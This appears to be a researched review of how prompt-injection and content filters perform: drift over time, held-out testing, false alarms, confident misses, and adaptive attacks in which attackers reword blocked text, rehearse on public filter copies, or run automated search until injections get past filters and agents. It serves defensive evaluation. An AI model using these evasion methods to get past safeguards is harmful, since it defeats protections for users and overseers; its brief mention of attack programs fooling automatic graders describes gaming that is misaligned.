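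The selection was strict, so the small number of words doesn't mean that such changes are rare. The old newspapers also avoided printing abuse, so a word that seems to have turned hateful recently may have had that sense in speech all along. The lexicon is good evidence that words change in this way, but we can't use it to work out how fast they change or how many errors a filter makes as a result.

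In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) tested an older hate-speech model on newer social media posts, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. Some of that drop may come from new slurs and new meanings for existing words, but it's impossible to say how much, because the two sets of posts can also differ in subject and in how people labelled them.

The researchers also tried to update a list of 749 toxic words automatically. Software represented each word by the contexts in which it appeared and proposed new words that people used in similar ways. This can detect a new sense, because a word that becomes an insult starts to appear among other insults. But when the researchers checked the proposals by hand, they rejected 36%, many of which would have caused false alarms.

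### Describing the method instead of the word

Since a list of code words goes out of date, a filter might do better with a description of how people make them. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of coded language with 11 classes and 33 finer mechanisms, such as respelling, sound-alikes, emoji and giving an existing word a new meaning. Two annotators labelled 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky and identified coded language in 44.8% of them. The researchers then asked three language models to find it, with and without the taxonomy in their instructions.

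With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.3%. The two other models improved by 1 and 3 percentage points. The taxonomy also helped all three models on 800 Chinese reviews that another team had labelled, which suggests that the mechanisms are not limited to English slang. But two of the four older taxonomies the researchers tried made GPT-5.4 perform slightly worse than it did with no taxonomy.

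With the taxonomy, the share of posts that GPT-5.4 caught rose from 58.7% to 95.2% for those that used formal codes, such as numbers in place of letters. For posts that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning, it rose from 56.2% to 71.1%, the lowest figure of any class with the taxonomy. A model can work out a formal code from a rule, but nothing in the spelling of "snowflake" shows that it has become an insult, so the model has to know the convention already or infer it from the context.

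Firoozfar and colleagues found that 14.8% of the coded expressions combined two or more mechanisms, which means that much of what looks new is a mixture of old methods. A taxonomy can cover those mixtures, but they acknowledge that a new mechanism may require a new class. They also stress that coded language does not always indicate harm, because vulnerable people use it to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

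### The price of being obscure

Someone who disguises a message to avoid a filter also risks confusing readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to five of the most important words in each, using seven strategies, which gave 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 disguised statements. Seven language models then judged whether each statement was misinformation and, as a separate task, tried to reconstruct the original words.

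As the researchers disguised more words, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and reconstruction in 33. Most models still recognised statements with respelled words, but two or three code words were usually enough to make them miss half the statements. However, code words were also the hardest to reconstruct. For one model, a single code word left only 40% of the originals recoverable.

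There seems to be a limit on how far people can disguise a public message before it stops working. Fillies and colleagues note that this limit depends on shared background, since a community that already knows the code can tolerate more disguise. Their evidence for the limit is indirect because they used models in place of human readers. The 700 statements also all come from 20 English sentences on one subject.

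The trade-off is less reassuring for prompt injection, because only the model has to understand the injection, and the attacker may not care whether any person can. As with encodings and less common languages, the attacker only needs a disguise that the model can interpret and the filter can't. A new sense of a word could create the same gap if a company upgrades its model but keeps an old filter, because the model may have learned the new sense and the filter may not.

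However, injections probably depend less on new word meanings than hate speech does. "Send", "file" and "delete" mean what they meant ten years ago, and an attacker rarely needs a code word for them. The range of normal requests changes more. Suppose nine in ten emails containing "your assistant can reply directly" are attacks when few people have AI assistants, but only one in ten is once assistants are common. The sentence still means the same thing, but a filter that learned to block it is now wrong nine times out of ten. As in the moderation studies, old labels become unreliable, but none of those studies measured this for injections.

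### New policies

Self-training can't adapt a filter to a new policy, even one introduced gradually, so someone has to supply the new rule. The filter labels each week's texts by the old rule, and retraining on those labels makes it more confident in that rule. A filter that had always allowed notes about deleting drafts would keep allowing them after 1 July, because nothing in the notes shows that the company now keeps drafts for seven years.

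*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail product that the Chinese security company Sangfor updates when customers or staff find something it has failed to handle. The paper distinguishes new forms of jailbreak from new harmful subjects, such as newly regulated material. Text on a new subject can look completely ordinary. In one case, a bank noticed that the guardrail was allowing requests for help with gambling.

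An older system, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), updates itself when it detects inputs unlike its training data. In its developers' tests, it reached its best defence against a new wave of attacks after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about two new subjects, it detected no such inputs and so never updated.

In Sangfor's system, staff first confirm the problem and provide at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts, half harmful and half harmless, and software keeps mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong. One such update raised the guardrail's F1 score for false claims about territorial sovereignty from 21.56 to 98.98 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked texts that are attacks. The previous update, which targeted a different threat, had barely changed the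 score for these claims.

The old guardrail missed 57% of harmful requests about gambling and blocked 67% of harmless requests written as role-play. A company that watches only for missed attacks would not notice the wrongly blocked requests until users complained.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a less common language, because the models that write the training texts were weak in that language. These are Sangfor's own results, and they count only threats that somebody had noticed. The update time is measured from when staff confirm a problem, so it excludes however long the guardrail had been wrong before that.

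Ming and colleagues kept people in the process, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples. Their results suggest that a company can keep up with even a sudden policy change, as long as someone knows about the change and can give examples of what the policy now covers.

### New models

A new model can change the risk even if the filter's miss rate stays the same. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports trials of injections from public web pages on several groups of models. The injections worked in 50 of 1,200 trials on small models (4.2%) and in 5 of 800 trials on closed-source models (0.6%).

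Suppose a filter misses 10% of 10,000 such injections, so 1,000 reach the model. If those 1,000 are typical, about 6 would succeed against a closed-source model and about 42 against a small one. A company that switched from a closed-source model to a small one to save money would face roughly seven times as many successful attacks, and testing the filter alone would not reveal the increase. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on five successes. Size is also an imperfect predictor of resistance, since the medium-sized models in the study resisted better than the large ones.

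The new model may also accept inputs that the old one didn't, such as images or stored notes. If the filter doesn't check them, its miss rate on email text will be accurate but will apply to only part of the traffic.

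## How many unfamiliar attacks do filters miss?

Published miss rates for ProtectAI v2, a publicly downloadable filter, range from 8% to 99.5%. The studies used the same released model but different attacks, harmless texts and thresholds. None of them used attack collections written to defeat this filter. Attackers who revise their text against a particular filter usually do better, so even the higher figures are not a worst case. This kind of failure is present from the first day of use, unlike the decay that sets in over months.

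### Why a random split flatters a filter

Developers usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of their labelled data, say 10%, and training on the rest. The test texts then come from the same sources as the training texts, so a high score may not show how well the classifier detects attacks from elsewhere. Suppose all the attacks come from an online hacking game and all the harmless texts from an office's old emails. A classifier can get a perfect score by learning that anything with a greeting and a signature is harmless, but it would then let through most injections that arrive by email.

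In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a classifier on a random 90% of the training pool. The classifier labelled all of the other 10% correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as some training prompt. Akhi then kept three types of attack out of training: disguised instructions, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test where calling everything an attack would have scored 66%. The classifier caught 18% of the disguised instructions. A classifier trained on a quarter of the prompts did about as well, so more data of the old kinds didn't help.

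A stricter test holds out a whole dataset. With 17 datasets, the developer trains the classifier on 16, tests it on the seventeenth, and repeats this until each dataset has been held out once. Learning to recognize the texts of a particular dataset then doesn't help the classifier, because the test texts come from a dataset it wasn't trained on.

### Eighteen datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to 18 public datasets with 105,000 texts, just under half of them malicious. Fomin merged two of the datasets for testing because they were so alike. The classifiers were probes, which read a language model's internal activity as it processes a text, rather than the text itself.

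In ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the texts together and tests on one fifth at a time, the probe's area under the curve (AUROC) was 0.996. When the whole test dataset was kept out of training, it was 0.912. The probe therefore ranked a harmless text above an attack in 8.8% of random pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often. Across four language models, the AUROC dropped by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

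The results behind these averages also vary widely between datasets and models. For one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included texts from the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. For another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the injections in a held-out dataset of tool results, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them. The cross-validation figures were above 0.99 for both models, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from those figures alone.

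Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin also examined the 50 features that most influenced the decision, and called a feature a shortcut if leaving out one of the datasets reduced its weight by at least half. By that standard, 28% of the top features were shortcuts on one model and 44% on another. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other choices gave shares between 14% and 56%.

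Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcuts found on Llama barely changed the result, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven remedies also failed, including giving some datasets more weight and training the classifier to ignore which dataset a text came from. They changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. When one remedy removed the signals that best identified a dataset, accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injections and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of those signals also help to identify attacks.

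Holding out one dataset can still overstate how well a filter handles unfamiliar attacks if a similar dataset stays in training. When Fomin held out both collections of plainly harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out the whole category of indirect injections made almost no difference.

At least one filter has done well on such tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for attempts to extract a developer's instructions. Its developers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, and the filter caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms. Its task is narrower, because every attack has the same goal. The harmless prompts in the test came from the same pool as those in training, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

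### Filters that companies can download

Fomin also ran released filters on the 18 datasets. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections at a false alarm rate of 4.2%. A filter from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but blocked 82.4% of harmless texts. Fomin's own probe caught about two thirds of indirect injections at a false alarm rate of 6.8%. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and this comparison favours Fomin's method over rival products. The main result is easier to trust because it counts against Fomin's own classifiers.

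Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen released filters on text closer to what an agent's filter has to screen. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in two sets of agent tests, AgentDojo and the customer-service simulation τ-bench, without any language model, so the results were harmless by construction. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it had changed. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has injections in emails, tables and answers about code. For each benchmark, Liu set every filter's threshold so that it blocked 1% of the harmless texts.

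PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other filter, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The filters' ranking on one of these benchmarks was practically no help in predicting their ranking on the other. The order changed a good deal even between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. One filter's detection rate fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while another's rose from 20.1% to 95.2%.

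PIGuard's training data explains its success on BIPIA. The data includes 1,116 texts from that benchmark, though none of the attacks that Liu used for testing. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the planted attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording evidently did not help PIGuard detect it inside a different kind of text.

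The best filter on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks, though it had trained on the same form of attack, with injections planted in documents and tool results. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%. These results are decent evidence that a filter can handle unfamiliar attacks, as long as they arrive in a familiar kind of text.

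### Language models as judges

A judge needs no training on attacks, which might help it cope with new ones, but its results depend heavily on its instructions. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the instructions and tested each on about 10,000 texts.

| Judge's instructions | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
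| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

When its instructions named the threat, the judge caught twice as many attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Giving it the analyst role mostly made it more suspicious. In that role, it blocked 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, which would make an email assistant useless. A judge's published miss rate therefore depends on its instructions as much as on the model.

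Current models are much better judges than Llama 3.1 8B, but they face the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on their collection of injected web pages, each paired with a clean copy. GPT-6 Astra blocked 14.3% of the clean pages and, judging from its accuracy, missed about 3.5% of the injected ones. Claude Opus 5.5 blocked 4.0% of the clean pages but missed about a fifth of the injected ones. These miss rates may be too low, because earlier models from the same two companies helped decide which pages counted as injected. Chen and colleagues' own small classifier had lower rates of both errors, but they had trained it on other pages from the same collection.

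### Subject, structure and disguise

A text can be unfamiliar in ways other than its form. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three classifiers on the same general prompts, then changed the subject, structure and spelling separately.

The subject test used 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, caught over 99% of the attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms, but only 43.5% of those phrased in terms of code. A much simpler classifier that only weighs words and word pairs caught 91.6% of the same code attacks. On legal text, both classifiers caught nearly all the attacks but also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages, compared with 1% or less in medicine and finance. DistilBERT's figures are averages over five training runs that varied widely, so the legal one in particular is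 only a rough estimate.

The structure test used harmless prompts that were wrapped in JSON, a data format, padded with other text, or given an official-sounding preface. The three classifiers blocked between 78% and 81% of them. The prompts came from a set about security topics, and the classifiers already blocked 38% to 47% of that set in its original form, so these changes roughly doubled the rate. Tool results are commonly formatted as JSON, so a filter that reacts this way would be a poor fit for an agent.

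The classifiers did best against disguised characters, catching 96% to 99% of attacks that used look-alike letters, digits in place of letters or invisible characters. But their training data included the same disguises, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new ones. Results from Akhi's classifier are better evidence, because it had never trained on disguised instructions.

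### Harmless text with suspicious words

Many filters block harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes three shortcuts behind false refusals: such words, an instruction's position in the text, and the topic.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced NotInject, the first widely used test of whether filters block harmless text. They identified words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. The open-source filters of the time correctly passed fewer than 60% of these sentences, which Li and Liu call close to random guessing. The filters did much worse than one that flags 5% of texts at random, which would have passed about 95%.

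Newer filters do much better on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one general safety filter blocked none of the sentences, though a filter that never checks for injections would do the same. Granite had the highest rates, blocking 1.8% of sentences with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

Success on such sentences also may not carry over to what people write. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security, instructions and related topics, writing 600 themselves and taking 872 from public collections. Their most accurate classifier blocked 48.1% of the prompts they wrote and 31.4% of the public ones. After they added 419 harmless prompts in the style of their own to its training data, it blocked only 0.1% of the prompts they wrote but still blocked 31.0% of the public ones. Testing only on their own prompts would have missed almost all of the remaining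 false alarms.

None of the three classifiers could, at any threshold, stay accurate on ordinary test data (an F1 score of at least 0.95) while blocking no more than 10% of the prompts from public collections. For comparison, a plain list of suspicious phrases caught 3.5% of attacks and blocked 22.9% of the harmless security prompts. So attacks and harmless security prompts share some vocabulary, and a classifier has to learn to tell them apart by more than those shared words.

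Training on more attacks can make a filter block more harmless text. Akhi added 24 examples of disguised and split instructions to the training data, and detection of disguised attacks in new formats rose from 23% to 96%. But the share of harmless encoded texts that the classifier blocked also rose, from 8% to 91%, because every encoded text it had trained on was an attack. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports the same problem over six rounds of added data. The number of disguised harmless requests its filter blocked tended to rise and fall with the number of disguised attacks it caught.

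Models trained to resist injections can also mistake harmless text for an attack. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with one such method, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing suspicious words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. The sample had only 61 texts.

False alarms don't always have such an obvious cause. In Liu's tests, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change. ProtectAI v2 blocked 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. Most tasks need several tool calls, so these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

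### Misses made with confidence

A company might accept an imperfect filter if it could send the doubtful cases to a person. For example, it could block texts that score above 0.7, pass those below 0.3 and have someone read the rest. This works only if the texts the filter gets wrong tend to score between 0.3 and 0.7.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examines which attacks get past ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 1% of harmless prompts in one dataset, then used the same threshold on the other datasets. The filters did well on jailbreaks, missing between 1% and 14%. They did worst on documents containing an instruction to change the form of the answer, such as translating it, and missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these.

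Yet the scores of the missed attacks hardly varied. In every test with at least ten misses, the average missed attack scored 0.01 or less, as if the filter had rated the text at least 99% likely to be harmless. Biswas points out that this is partly because a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. But the threshold was still two to thirty times the average missed attack's score.

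ProtectAI v2 missed 104 of the 150 answer-changing instructions and scored them all below 0.028, so none would reach the person who reviews doubtful cases. To find them, someone would have to read the texts with the lowest scores, which are most of the texts the filter receives. False alarms can also have extreme scores. In one training run, Shire and Kim's best classifier gave 32.1% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a rule like the one above would block them without review.

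The problem is less severe for a filter that ranks texts well. Biswas also tested a language model as a judge, and it missed 80.5% of the answer-changing instructions, again with high confidence. But its AUROC was 0.91, so most attacks scored higher than most harmless documents, even though all the scores were tiny. Having a person review the few per cent of texts with the highest scores, however low those are, could catch some of these attacks. This would not help with ProtectAI v2, whose AUROC of 0.42 on the same test is worse than guessing.

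The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 22% of the injections that contained scams or misinformation, but 69% of those that only changed the answer. Biswas attributes the misses to what the filters respond to, and this one seems to respond more to harmful subject matter than to an instruction that doesn't belong, such as the caterer's request for a compliment.

Some of the missed attacks would have failed anyway. Biswas ran the injections on two small models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. The attacks that the filters missed worked about as often as those they caught, so the filters weren't missing only the weak ones. All 210 injections came from BIPIA, and another source might give different rates.

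### Which results can be compared?

The table brings together results from the tests above that measured both errors.

| Test | Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin: indirect injections | ProtectAI v2 | 92% | 4.2% |
| Fomin: indirect injections | Deepset | under 0.1% | 82.4% |
| Liu: AgentDojo | ProtectAI v2 | 99.5% | 1% |
| Liu: AgentDojo | PIGuard | 97.9% | 1% |
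| Liu: AgentDojo | Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 1% |
| Liu: BIPIA | ProtectAI v2 | 99.3% | 1% |
| Liu: BIPIA | PIGuard | 4.9% | 1% |
| Liu: BIPIA | Horizon-Labs | 62.3% | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues: web pages | GPT-6 Astra | about 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: web pages | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% | 4.0% |
| Shire and Kim: code | DistilBERT | 56.5% | 2.9% |
| Shire and Kim: legal text | DistilBERT | 0.8% | 25.4% |
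| Biswas: answer-changing instructions | ProtectAI v2 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Biswas: answer-changing instructions | Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Biswas: answer-changing instructions | Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Akhi: three attack types held out | Akhi's classifier | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| Akhi: three attack types held out | ProtectAI v2 | 8.4% | 2.6% |

Only rows from the same test are directly comparable, because those filters were run on the same texts. Liu's rows are the easiest to compare. Every filter there has the same false alarm rate, so the one that misses the fewest attacks is the best on that benchmark. In Biswas's test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 beats ProtectAI v2, with the same miss rate and fewer false alarms. Neither size of Prompt Guard 2 beats the other, because one has the lower miss rate and the other has the lower false alarm rate. The same is true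 of the two models in Chen and colleagues' test. Akhi's last two rows fairly compare results but not methods, because Akhi deliberately left attack types out of training that ProtectAI v2 may well have trained on.

Rows from different tests can disagree even when the tests use the same attacks. Biswas and Liu both took injections from BIPIA, yet ProtectAI v2 missed 69.3% in Biswas's test and 99.3% in Liu's. Most of that difference comes from the filter's threshold. Biswas had set the threshold on short standalone prompts, and at that setting the filter blocked 39.7% of BIPIA's harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to block 1% of those documents, the miss rate rose to between 98% and 99%, close to Liu's figure. The two tests agree less on the smaller Prompt Guard 2, which missed 68% of attacks in Liu's test and all of the answer-changing instructions in Biswas's. Liu's test also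 included other kinds of attack, such as injections in answers about code.

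## How well do filters hold when attackers adapt to them?

The attacks in a fixed test set usually come from people who had never seen the filter and can't revise an attack it blocks. A real attacker can reword the blocked text and try again. When researchers allow this, attack success rates often rise from near zero to above 90%. One family of filters, built for a few dangerous subjects, has held up much better, but it guards against jailbreaks rather than injections.

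### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Suppose an office's filter blocks every email that scores 0.3 or more, and the caterer's email scores 0.4. A fixed test ends there and counts the attack as caught. In an adaptive test, the caterer finds out that the email never arrived, rewrites the third sentence and sends it again. If the new version scores 0.25 and the assistant obeys it, the filter has failed.

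The two tests measure different quantities. With *s*(*x*) for the score of a text and *t* for the threshold, as before:

- A fixed test measures the share of attacks *x* in the set for which *s*(*x*) < *t*.
- An adaptive test measures the share of tasks for which the attacker can find, in at most *n* attempts, a text *x* that has *s*(*x*) < *t* and also makes the model do what the attacker wants.

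A fixed test measures a filter's average performance on texts written for another purpose, whereas an adaptive test measures its performance against the best text the attacker can find. A filter that misses 1% of a fixed set can therefore fail on nearly every task in an adaptive test. But the attacker's text must also influence the model, which helps the defender somewhat, because wording mild enough to pass the filter may be too mild to do that.

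Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. The assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a stolen key, but not a whole cipher system. Most filters have nothing like a key. A filter that is secure only against people who know nothing about it stops being secure once attackers study it. Anyone can download the ProtectAI v2 filter, and an attacker can learn a good deal about a private filter by watching what it blocks.

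Even an adaptive test can't prove that a filter is secure, because a better attacker might succeed where the tester failed. Nasr and colleagues say that passing such a test means only that the test didn't show the defence to be broken.

### Twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026) is the best-known adaptive test of defences for language models. Its fourteen authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

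Their automated attacks all repeat the same cycle. A program generates some texts, scores how well each one works against the defended model, and uses the most promising to generate the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the version of this attack they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successes by hand, because an attack program can learn to fool an automatic grader without achieving the attack's goal.

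Eight of the twelve defences are not filters, and most of them did no better than the filters. Two of them change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. For a model with extra training against injections, the rates were 2% and 96%.

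Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it takes the same actions. It relies partly on the attacker not knowing the second request. Secrecy gave some protection, but on one model the search attack still succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% when the attacking program knew how MELON works.

The four filters were ProtectAI v2, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor, a commercial product from Google. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each pair. They counted a pair as broken if any attempt made the agent carry out the attacker's task. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

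| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts before the first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looks perfect in the first column of results, and a developer who tested only the fixed attack would have had no reason to doubt it. PIGuard was still the most resistant of the four filters. Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely stopped even the fixed attack, so adaptation doesn't fully explain their poor results.

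The filters also raised the median number of attempts the attacker needed, from 13 with no filter to between 21 and 46. The median leaves out pairs that the attack never broke, so it somewhat understates the effort. The extra attempts would matter to an attacker who has to send each one to a real victim, but hardly to one who can run them on a computer overnight.

The results also depend on the model behind the filter. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter, so its results cannot be used to compare the filters. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of pairs with no filter, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor, 75% with Prompt Guard and 81% with ProtectAI v2. ProtectAI v2 probably did not make the agent easier to attack, because the researchers had to exclude some of the attacker's tasks for that filter and the search varies a lot from run to run. They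 suspect that several runs per pair would also have made the rates for GPT-5 Mini much higher.

### What the filters cost in false alarms

The last column of the table shows how false alarms affect tasks rather than individual texts. With no filter, the agent completed 74% of ordinary tasks. With ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard, it completed 39%, so each filter stopped nearly half the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. This agrees with Liu's finding that ProtectAI v2 blocks many harmless tool results.

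This also helps explain why the two studies disagree about PIGuard. It caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections when Liu limited it to blocking 1% of harmless texts, yet no fixed attack in the table got past it. If the agent loses half its tasks, the filter must be blocking far more than 1% of harmless texts. The attacks also differed, but blocking so much probably explains much of PIGuard's resistance in the table. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last at an acceptable false alarm rate.

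Many of the texts that beat the filters contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user's instructions. They read like office notes, so blocking them would cause more false alarms. The attacks also used techniques that researchers had already documented, so an adaptive attacker can beat a filter without inventing a new class of injection.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* suggests why trained defences both refuse harmless requests and miss attacks. Li et al. (2026) report that inserting a single token common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%. A defence that reacts to such tokens can refuse honest users who include them, and attackers can evade it by leaving them out.

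Nasr and colleagues describe filters as easy to deploy and able to stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them "a useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence. They also found that their attacks still got through when several filters were combined.

### Would a real attacker have the same advantages?

In the filter tests, the search program received the filter's verdict and exact score after every attempt, along with what the agent did. An outsider who emails an injection to a stranger's assistant gets none of this information and may never learn whether the assistant opened the email.

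But an outside attacker can test attacks in advance. ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all public, so an attacker can run a private copy and see its scores. Model Armor is proprietary, but an attacker might practise against it by becoming a customer. If the victim uses a commercial assistant, the attacker may be able to open an account, try attacks there, and send the victim only the text that worked.

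An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the target still has to guess what the user will ask, what instructions the developer has written and where the developer has set the threshold. A text that works in one setting may fail in another. The rates in the table therefore describe a well-equipped attacker with a good copy of the target, and would be too high as a forecast for ordinary hostile email.

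The assumption is much easier to accept for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and sees every reply. But the provider can notice when one account triggers the filter forty times in an afternoon and suspend it. Nasr's tests did not include that risk.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed text into a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and found out whether they had tricked it. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They had less information about the defence than the search program did, though more feedback than most outsiders would get.

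The researchers compared the contestants with the search program on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the program broke 69% with 800 attempts at each. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario against a single program. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the program. A good human attacker and a good program were thus roughly equal in 2025.

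Success rates per submission from the contest are much harder to interpret. In the Prompt Guard challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have caused the higher rate, since it only blocks text. More likely, contestants who had already succeeded kept submitting variations because shorter attacks earned more points. Each of these challenges also used only one pair of tasks. The finding that somebody always got through is more reliable than the percentages.

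Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected human attacks on a larger scale for *Gandalf the Red*. Their 279,000 attacks came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a secret. They argue that a test should model attackers and honest users separately, because a defence meant to stop attackers also burdens honest users, and that it should follow an attacker through a whole series of attempts.

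They found that a defence can make a product worse without blocking any requests. For example, if a developer adds warnings about attacks to the model's instructions, the model may give honest users less helpful answers. A false alarm rate would not reflect this, since no request was refused. Three things improved the balance between security and usefulness: restricting the product to a narrow range of tasks, using several layers of defence, and adapting the defence to the attacker's behaviour. An adaptive system could become stricter with someone who has just sent five suspicious messages, without changing how it treats everyone else.

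### From the first attempt to the fifteenth

An attacker can benefit from adapting within 15 attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. After each round, the attacker reads the defender's reply and can change its approach. The attack succeeds in 0–1% of cases when only the first round counts, and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. Both calculations use the same scenarios, models and scoring, so the difference comes from the additional rounds.

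The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, which favours the attacker. A defender that had a record of fourteen suspicious messages might treat the fifteenth more cautiously. But a web page or email often reaches an assistant with no record of earlier attempts, so the assumption is fairly realistic for indirect injection.

Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone. A company that tests its product with only one attacking model could therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several would produce. The attacks were also very different from those in existing benchmarks, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.14, where identical texts score 1. A filter trained on those benchmarks would therefore have had little training on attacks like these.

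Models with similar average attack success rates can differ greatly in a particular scenario. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% against Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. The 945 recorded contests included only 15 for each defender in each scenario, so these last two rates represent nine successes and one. Even with such small numbers, the confidence intervals (36–80% and 1–30%) don't overlap. The models' rankings mostly differed from one scenario to the next, so a company can't use the overall score to choose the safest model for its own product.

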